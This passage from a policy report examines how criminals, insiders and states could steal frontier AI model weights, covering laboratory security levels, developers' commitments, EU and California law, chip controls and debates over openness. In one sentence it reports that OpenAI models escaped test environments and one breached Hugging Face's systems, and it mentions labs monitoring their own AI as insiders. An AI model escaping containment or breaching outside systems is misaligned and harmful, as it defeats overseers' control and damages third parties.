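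RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. At SL3 the limit applies only to servers where researchers run their own code. At SL4 it covers every connection from where the weights are stored, and RAND suggests an annual limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that averages about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens. A single busy server could exceed that while answering customers' questions, so a company with millions of users would need either a much higher limit or many separate installations.

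No practical limit on data transfers would protect the memo, because researchers have to exchange far more than 100 kilobytes to do their jobs. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exploiting people and careless procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An employee can reveal an idea in a conference talk without realising that it is secret.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation central to protecting ideas. A laboratory divides its information, staff and systems so that few people know a whole method. For example, one team might know how the laboratory prepares its training data and another how it adjusts the weights during training, while only a few managers know both. At the security level meant to stop syndicates and insiders, the laboratory also classifies documents by sensitivity, separates its networks and checks its suppliers.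 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could probably do this. Stopping capable states might require shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would change daily work much more than guarding a file does.

### What the leading developers promise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others make no public commitment about which attackers they can stop. The leading companies' published frameworks differ in the same way.

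| Developer | Framework | Attackers the security should stop | Excluded or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026, keeping protections from 2025 | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees | Sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, states that target the company, and about ten very capable non-state groups |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025, updated April 2026 | From opportunistic professionals to standard state operations, depending on the model | Syndicates and insiders, unless the model can greatly speed up AI research |
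| OpenAI | May 2026 | Insiders | No class of outside attacker named |
| xAI | August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | States, and possibly insiders |
| Meta | February 2025 | Hacking and theft in general | No class of attacker named |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it designed to stop non-state attackers from stealing model weights. The policy's list of changes shows that Anthropic narrowed this aim in May 2025. The aim had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made the change about a week before it activated ASL-3 for a new model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for weakening the standard at the last minute. He interpreted the change as excusing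 Anthropic from having to stop any employee with access to systems that handle the weights.

That exclusion matters a great deal for organised crime. A gang that wants Anthropic's weights would get the most help from an engineer who already works with those systems, and the promise no longer clearly covers such engineers. As written, SL3 is broader, since it counts disgruntled employees among the attackers a laboratory should stop. Anthropic still plans to monitor insiders, including its own AI systems, by logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour.

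For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. At the highest threshold, it says, even a malicious employee with maximum access should not get significant help in causing a catastrophe, and internal controls should also restrict the chief executive. But Anthropic will not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

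Google DeepMind's 2025 framework links security to what a model can do. It recommends SL2 for a model that could significantly help people cause mass casualties with biological weapons, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate the research. A terrorist group would probably be more interested in the first model than in the other two, but the first gets the weakest protection. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders or a syndicate that spends months on one target. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so its actual security may be better than the recommended minimum.

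OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes measures that resemble SL3, including approval by several people, limits on how fast staff can use the interfaces to unreleased models, staff screening, monitoring and outside attack tests. But OpenAI does not name the outside attackers it expects to stop, so others have no clear standard for judging whether these measures are strong enough. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

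xAI makes the most direct promise about non-state attackers and gives few details of how it will keep it. Meta's framework says that it will protect its most dangerous models against hacking, but for models at its highest risk level it promises only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Differences in security between laboratories matter because a gang does not need any particular company's model. If four laboratories are well protected and a fifth is not, the gang can steal the fifth's model, which may be almost as good. A company that improves its security therefore protects its own secrets but may do little to stop criminals from obtaining a frontier model.

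### Warnings, new defences and outside checks

RAND's urgent recommendations in 2024 included central storage, fewer people with access, safer interfaces and insider-threat programmes. RAND considered most of them achievable within about a year, but found that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them. Recent reports suggest that at least one leading company was still catching up in 2026.

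Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been warning the company about its security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

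The complaints were mostly about algorithmic secrets. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which its staff used for code and messages. This arrangement is almost the opposite of the compartmentalisation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, and a single bribed engineer or stolen account could have exposed work from much of the company. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

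OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all its code or the models' weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that the security programme was working.

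The five sources are anonymous, and former employees may remember an argument they lost as worse than it was. But one source said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security systems. If that is true, management seems to have decided the weaknesses were serious.

Two other employees had emailed executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a *New York Times* investigation published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments, and one breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. No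 criminal group stole anything in that incident, but monitoring that fails to contain a model during a test might also miss a human intruder.

Laboratories have also hired people with experience of espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building where even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees.

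The companies took these steps mainly because of foreign governments, but many of the steps would also obstruct a criminal gang. A closed-off meeting room is harder to bug, and someone who has investigated spies may recognise the small favours that often come before blackmail. Turnstiles offer no protection against a contractor in another country who can reset passwords. Anthropic reported in a filing before its stock-market listing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there. The passage Constantin quotes does not identify who was behind the applications, so they could have come from North Korea, rival companies, criminals or individuals who wanted a salary.

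Outsiders have few ways to check how well these defences work. OpenAI's framework mentions an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how a company manages information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether controls worked over a period of months. Neither tests whether a syndicate could steal the weights. OpenAI also uses outside attack teams, which are closer to what SL3 requires, but a company has a good reason not to publish the weaknesses these teams find. It could still publish who did the tests, what kind of attacker they imitated and whether the testers reached the weights.

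According to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the same level of access as employees for safety reviews. The reviews assess the safety of Anthropic's AI and are not a general audit of its defences against theft, but the arrangement shows that a laboratory can let independent experts work inside its systems. It also gives attackers more accounts to target, so the laboratory has to protect and monitor METR's researchers as carefully as its own staff.

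### The cost to research speed

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described the position of AI leaders in a tense competition as "can't sacrifice velocity for security". SL3 alone calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. Security measures also slow researchers, who have to wait for approvals and work through restricted interfaces.

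A rough calculation shows when the delay would be worth it. Suppose that SL3 measures slow a laboratory's research by 5 per cent, or 2.6 weeks a year, and that a theft would help a rival catch up by six months, or 26 weeks. The measures make up for the delay if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 10 percentage points. If they cut it from 20 to 5 per cent, they save the laboratory an average of 3.9 weeks of its lead a year, 1.3 weeks more than it loses to the delay.

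The result changes if the thief is a gang that will use the model for fraud or hacking. The laboratory's rivals gain nothing, so it loses much less of its lead, and most of the harm falls on the gang's victims. A laboratory that thinks only about the race will therefore spend too little on stopping criminals, even if it spends enough on stopping competitors. Some defences, such as a safer interface, block both kinds of thief, but a laboratory worried mainly about rivals has less reason to protect an older model that a gang would still find useful.

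### Suspicion by nationality

Staff vetting can turn into suspicion of foreigners, and American laboratories depend heavily on researchers from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The US Department of Justice ran its China Initiative against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, and ended it after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent unfairly. In a survey of about 1,300 such scientists that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

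Nationality would also be a poor guide to who might help a criminal. Gangs have bribed people for their access to systems, and debt or anger may be a more useful warning sign for a security team than nationality. The North Korean workers who got remote jobs with stolen American identities would pass a test that favoured Americans. The argument for considering foreign ties is stronger when the attacker is a government, because it can threaten an employee's relatives in that country. Even then, an employee under threat is more likely to ask the company for help if the company has not already treated them as a suspect.

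Any vetting will wrongly flag many honest people, because thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom five would steal for a criminal group. A check that identifies 80 per cent of thieves and flags 2 per cent of honest employees would flag four thieves and about 100 innocent people. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look at the person's access and circumstances, not to dismissal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards at the levels meant to stop states. This could exclude many foreign researchers, since governments rarely give security clearance to non-citizens.

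### When secrecy silences safety concerns

Rules against leaks can also stop employees from warning others about danger. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risks. They accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets.

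Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it can be to distinguish a leak from a warning. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He said that he had sent the board a memo about poor protection against theft, and that the company's human resources staff had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He also said that the official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, and that the document contained nothing sensitive. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal, and the public evidence is not enough to establish who was right.

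Compartmentalisation makes employees less likely to report dangerous work, because someone who sees only part of a project may not recognise that the whole is dangerous. Close monitoring may also discourage them from speaking up, since a system that detects an engineer collecting files for a gang might also detect one collecting evidence for a regulator. Fear of speaking up also weakens security, because the company depends on employees to report colleagues who behave strangely or outsiders who offer them money.

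In early 2026, Anthropic updated its policy against retaliation to give employees more ways to report possible breaches of its safety policy and to let them make informal enquiries first. Internal channels like these help only if managers act on what they hear. OpenAI employees took concerns to the board, according to Reuters, and some still felt that nothing would change. An independent outside body could hear such concerns without exposing the company's secrets to competitors or thieves. An employee can report a skipped safety test without revealing how the company trained the model, so a confidentiality rule can cover the training method and still permit the report.

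## What governments and the law can do

Legal duties are harder for a company to escape than its own security promises, which it can rewrite. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders it aimed to stop. The European Union and California now both impose duties that apply before any theft occurs. Older laws on trade secrets, hacking, terrorism and sanctions apply mainly after one.

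### Europe's security duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not define "adequate", but a code of practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) must set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop.

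The goal must include "non-state external threats". The code defines these almost exactly as RAND defines a crime syndicate's operation, but changes the $1 million budget to €1 million. The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. This requirement is broader than Anthropic's own policy, although Anthropic signed the code in 2025.

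Many of the required measures resemble those in SL3, including encryption, limits on access and background checks. A company must also keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, and test the integrity of its staff from time to time. If someone steals the weights, the company has to tell the EU's AI Office within five days of finding out.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with sales of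 €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely begun. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

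A criminal group could still find gaps. The detailed measures protect weights but barely cover research ideas, which are easier to steal. A model that a company uses only internally and never places on the European market may fall outside the Act, even though stealing it would give a thief the longest lead. The code also exempts any model weaker than one whose weights are already public. At the current pace of open models, this exemption could free a developer from these duties four to eight months after release. The exemption makes sense if the public model is better at everything, but an older closed model might still be better at one dangerous skill.

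### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Unlike the European code, the law does not specify which attackers companies must protect against, so a company with weak security can comply by describing it accurately.

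Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The definition includes the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a gang copied a model and sold it quietly, this part of the definition would probably not apply, and the state might learn of the theft only after someone was hurt.

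California's first AI safety law did not cover the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any theft of model weights that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if no one had been hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the law's narrower scope a mistake.

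SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic has recently been spending on compute every 13 minutes. Smaller developers are exempt from the framework duty. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. A gang looking for the easiest target would also look to these companies.

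New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether California should require independent checks, place auditors inside companies and widen incident reporting. A federal task force is challenging state AI laws, including California's, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Britain relies on a voluntary code, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is meant to feed into an international standard.

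### Vetting and threat intelligence

A laboratory vetting an applicant can telephone referees but cannot search an intelligence agency's files. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan for American policy on very advanced AI, proposes that governments help with vetting by relaxing anti-discrimination rules that discourage thorough background checks. It also proposes that security agencies tell AI companies more about how attackers operate, as the American programme CRISP already does for electricity companies.

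This help would probably work better against some infiltrators than others. A government can notice that an applicant's identity belongs to someone who already has two other jobs, which might expose a false remote worker. It may also know that a supplier's owner has links to organised crime. It is unlikely to identify in advance an honest engineer whom a gang later blackmails. In the EU, data protection law also restricts how private companies handle criminal records.

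Hendrycks and colleagues would also let companies and agencies share the names of dismissed employees who pose a high security risk. That might stop a thief from moving to another laboratory. It could also end the career of someone whose former employer mistook a warning for a leak, so anyone listed would need to be able to see the accusation and appeal it.

### Who buys chips and who rents them

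The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and forbid supplying groups on American terrorism lists. Because the rules target countries and named organisations, they do little to stop a gang from buying eight chips in Texas through a front company. That sale needs no export licence because nothing is exported.

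Renting computing power is even simpler. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models. The proposal was not final more than a year later. Even under a strict version, a cloud company would have trouble spotting a gang that used a stolen identity and spent $17,500 a month, as a small start-up might. Nor would the company have to report the gang for training a model, because the gang would be running one that someone else had trained.

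Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track every high-end chip. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chip and its buyer, and would report each resale. Inspectors would compare the records with what they found in data centres and check that owners had really destroyed old chips.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot speed the reply up to make it look closer. Several servers can therefore establish roughly which country the chip is in.

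Location checks would not expose a gang operating in a permitted country. A related proposal, under which a chip would need regular electronic permission to keep working, would help more. The chip's maker could refuse permission after a theft, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone. The crews who steal AI hardware from lorries would then have little to sell. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such locks to be perfect, and millions of older chips would not have them.

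### Prosecuting the thief

In the United States, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, and economic espionage up to fifteen. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, of economic espionage and other crimes. Separate laws punish breaking into computers, and a laboratory can also sue. These laws apply even to a gang member who has never entered the country, if an accomplice did part of the work there.

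Prosecutors can use trade-secret law only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A laboratory that let thousands of people read a research memo might have a weaker case than one that restricted access. The information also has to remain secret. If a gang posts a model's weights online, a court can punish the gang but will struggle to stop millions of strangers from using them.

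Arresting suspects is harder. Russia and China have not joined the main treaty on cooperation against computer crime, the Budapest Convention of 2001. The United Nations opened a wider treaty for signature in October 2025, but signing it does not oblige a government to hand over its own citizens.

Longer prison sentences would do little to deter a protected gang, as the earlier rule for deciding whether a theft pays shows. In that example, a gang with a 30 per cent chance of being caught expected to gain $1 million. Doubling its loss if caught from $10 million to $20 million turns that gain into an expected loss of $2 million. But if a friendly government has cut the chance of being caught to 5 per cent, doubling the loss only reduces the expected gain from $3.5 million to $3 million. The law is a much greater threat to employees who live near the laboratory than to the foreign gang that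 recruits them.

### Terrorism and sanctions lists

American law makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a foreign organisation on the State Department's terrorism list. Support includes money, equipment, training and expert advice, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. JNIM has been on the list since 2018. An engineer who knowingly gave it model weights, or a consultant who knowingly helped it get the model running, would almost certainly be breaking this law.

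In February 2025 the United States added eight Latin American criminal organisations to its list of foreign terrorist organisations. One of them is the Cártel del Noreste, a successor to the Zetas, who built the private radio network. Someone who works on AI for that cartel now risks a terrorism charge, even if the cartel cares only about money.

The charge of supporting a listed terrorist group applies only if the group is already on the list. The United States listed Aum Shinrikyo in October 1997, two and a half years after the sarin attack in Tokyo. Prosecutors can also charge someone who knowingly helps an unlisted group prepare a terrorist crime, but they have to prove a link to that crime. An engineer who sells model weights to a broker without knowing who the final buyer is may escape both charges.

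Sanctions cut a group off from banks, suppliers and customers. They can also stop a laboratory from paying a ransom. The US Treasury can fine a company for paying a sanctioned gang even if the company did not know the gang's identity. The threat of a fine should discourage extortion by making a ransom less certain, but it may also encourage a victim to hide what happened. Gangs can avoid sanctions by changing their names. After the Treasury sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019, security researchers linked it to a series of ransomware brands, including one that it shared with other criminals.

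### After the weights have gone

Police can sometimes recover stolen money. After Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoins to a ransomware gang in 2021, American investigators seized almost 64 of them. Recovering a model's stolen weights would achieve much less, because the thieves could have another copy.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explores this problem through an imagined theft. An American company has built a model that can plan, carry out experiments and speed up AI research, but has paused work because its safeguards are not ready. American intelligence agencies notice signs that foreign governments know about the model, but before anyone acts, another country steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. That country then uses the model to build stronger systems and either loses control of them or turns them against other countries.

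Wasil and colleagues conclude that a government has few options once it learns of a planned theft, so most of the effort must come earlier. At that point, it could lock down the data centre, warn the suspected attacker through diplomats or disrupt the attacker's computers before the theft. It could also move the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. They also recommend regular interviews with AI researchers, a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors inside companies, a permanent emergency unit and practice drills.

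If the thief in this scenario were a gang, there would be no embassy to warn, and a government sheltering the gang might deny knowing it. But a gang would probably have few chips and could not quickly build a stronger system. If investigators found its only server within hours, they might prevent most of the harm. Europe's five-day reporting deadline is too long for that, since a thief with a fast connection could copy a one-terabyte model more than 50 times in five days.

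Police can act together across borders when they have time to prepare. In February 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized 34 servers from LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs, but LockBit had a new website running within a week. A similar raid on a gang with stolen model weights would be worth attempting, but the government would have to assume that the gang still had a copy.

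After a theft, the emergency unit would try to limit the harm the stolen model could do. The developer knows the model's abilities better than the thief does, and could use its own copy to find the software flaws that the gang was likely to find, so that hospitals and power companies could repair them first. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, companies that manufacture DNA would need to know which orders to watch for. None of this can start until the developer admits the theft, so a law that punishes late reporting more heavily than the breach would give the unit a better chance of acting in time.

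### The shared interest of rival states

Most of these laws apply only within one country, but model weights can be moved across borders. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival powers could cooperate on this problem while competing on almost everything else. In their view, the United States and China can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one of them control over the other. They argue that such threats work poorly against "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) because these are less predictable, so the powers should keep dangerous capabilities away from them.

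The precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists for their own safety. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped pay to secure its nuclear and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if the United States began to guard its advanced chips like enriched uranium, China might do the same.

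They would therefore have laboratories make themselves secure enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release a model for ideological reasons, but not try to stop a superpower. Security against a superpower could take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers, many of them Chinese. It would also interfere with deterrence, because each power needs to see what the other is building.

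In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Barnett and Scher identify a weakness in this plan, which needs security strong enough to keep non-state actors out but weak enough to let rival states in. Nobody knows whether such a level of security exists or would last. If AI agents give a small gang skills that only intelligence agencies once had, any security that still lets the agencies in will let the gang in too. A state that steals a model may also guard its copy badly, allowing the gang to steal that copy instead.

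States also do not always share an interest in stopping criminals. Some governments tolerate gangs that attack foreigners, or hire gangs for sabotage. A government might want to keep a biological weapon from al-Qaida but still welcome a local gang's offer of a stolen American AI model. Cooperation therefore seems more realistic on mass-casualty terrorism than on theft in general.

### What Resolution 1540 would and would not cover

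UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is an existing legal model for such cooperation. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution binds every state. Governments must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw attempts to obtain them. They must also account for and guard related materials, and control their borders and exports.

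UN Security Council Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but a government that knowingly gave terrorists a model to help them make a biological weapon would probably violate it. It is much less clear whether the resolution obliges governments to protect such a model from theft. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that could help make these weapons only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers that technology.

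A government could add model weights to its national export control list, and the United States briefly did. In January 2025 it announced export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were public. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Department of Commerce said it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it.

A UN Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to make laboratories guard their most dangerous models, to criminalise the trade in stolen model weights and to report thefts to other governments. It would be harder to draft than Resolution 1540 was in 2004, because frontier models, unlike nuclear bombs, have lawful private uses, and millions of people use them at work. Compliance would also be uneven. Resolution 1540 prescribes no automatic penalty, and many states have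 been slow to pass the laws it requires.

### Why weights are harder to guard than uranium

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a group needs | About 25 kilograms, the international inspectors' yardstick for one bomb | 8 to 40 to run a stolen model, tens of thousands to build one | One copy |
| How the owner discovers a theft | The stock weighs less than it should | Chips are missing | Possibly never, since the original is still there |
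| Lawful private users | Very few | Thousands of companies | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| What recovery achieves | The thief no longer has it | The thief no longer has them | The thief may have another copy |

Nuclear secrets also leak. Investigators found designs for a compact warhead on computers belonging to members of the Khan network. But the designs were useless without uranium or plutonium, which governments could still control. Stolen AI model weights are already a finished product, and the thief needs only a few chips to run them.

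Hendrycks and colleagues argue that controlling compute "substantially limits" rogue actors, and cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. But a group that steals a trained model doesn't need the compute to train it.

If the world had 10 million advanced chips and governments could account for 99.9 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough to run 1,250 copies of a one-terabyte model, but too few to train a frontier model at today's scale. Chip controls are therefore a good way to keep criminals and terrorists from building AGI themselves, but would do little to stop them from using one that somebody else has built. To prevent that, governments depend on the model's weights staying secret, so they cannot prevent it if the developer publishes them.

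### The dispute over openness

European law treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, but it lets the developer publish those weights if the developer judges the risk acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues think publication could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because a superpower would probably keep the weights to itself, while published weights would be permanently available to any terrorist group with a computer. The researchers propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

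Supporters of openness reply that secrecy also harms people. Published weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries use and adapt AI without asking an American or Chinese company for permission. Independent researchers can look for flaws and backdoors that a developer has missed or concealed. Defenders can run a published model on systems too sensitive to connect to someone else's service. If only a few companies or governments hold the best models, the public has to trust them not to abuse that power.

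Barnett and Scher compare possible futures and rate the danger of misuse as high if governments leave AI companies mostly alone, partly because they expect companies to publish very capable models. If the United States runs a secretive national project instead, they rate the danger of misuse as low but the danger of a lasting authoritarian regime as high. These ratings are judgements, and they favour a third course, in which countries build the means to halt dangerous development everywhere.

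The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that sharing methods openly would make it harder for one developer to monopolise advanced AI, but would also narrow the gap between competitors in the race. Theft also narrows that gap, but without benefiting the public.

The case for restricting a model is strongest where one successful attack could kill many people and the defence is slow. Vaccines take months to make and distribute, while a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so the case for publishing it is stronger, perhaps after defenders have had a few months' head start. Because a developer cannot undo publication but can always publish later, waiting keeps both options open.

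Even a narrow ban would be difficult to run. Testers would have to agree on what an expert virologist can do. They would also have to allow for improvements after publication, because a model that falls just short of that standard might reach it with further training. The ban would also need China's agreement, because its companies publish many of the strongest open models. In 2024 a US government review found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring their risks instead.

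### A safety helpline for unknown developers

At the 2017 Prague workshop, Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested a more limited form of openness, in which safety research would be free to use through "a kind of 'AI safety helpline'". Anyone could get help without revealing who they were or what they were building. The aim was to reach even unknown developers, who would otherwise stay away for fear of losing their competitive edge.

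The proposal makes sense if the main danger is an accident. A gang that runs a powerful stolen model does not want to lose control of it, and its neighbours would be safer if it knew how to prevent that. But it cannot hire a well-known safety researcher or ask the developer for support. Secrecy also cut Aum Shinrikyo off from outside advice, but that isolation saved lives because the sect was trying to kill people.

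Making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more reliable for criminals. Research on why safeguards fail can show someone how to remove them. An adviser who does not know what a caller is building cannot tell whether a question about controlling a model comes from a nervous start-up or a group planning an attack.

Whether the helpline does more good than harm depends on who calls. Suppose ten unknown groups use it, eight careless and two malicious. Suppose also that its advice cuts each careless group's chance of accidentally causing a disaster from 10 to 5 per cent, but raises each malicious group's chance of a successful attack from 20 to 30 per cent. The expected number of accidents falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the expected number of attacks rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If accidents and attacks are equally bad, the helpline does more good than harm. With six careless groups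 and four malicious ones, expected accidents fall by 0.3 and expected attacks rise by 0.4, so it does more harm than good.

American law would also make the personal advice risky. An adviser who realised that a caller belonged to a listed terrorist group and carried on helping could be guilty of giving the group material support. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld the ban on such support even against people who wanted to teach listed groups how to settle disputes peacefully. Anonymity might protect an adviser who did not know about the caller's membership, but a service designed to avoid finding out would attract prosecutors' attention.

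Publishing general safety research avoids most of these problems. Any developer can read it without identifying itself, nobody gives a terrorist individual help, and other researchers can correct mistakes. However, a developer with an unusual problem would get more use from a conversation than from a public library of methods. A helpline could offer that conversation to callers willing to identify themselves in confidence, but the gangs and sects that most worried the workshop's participants would probably never call.
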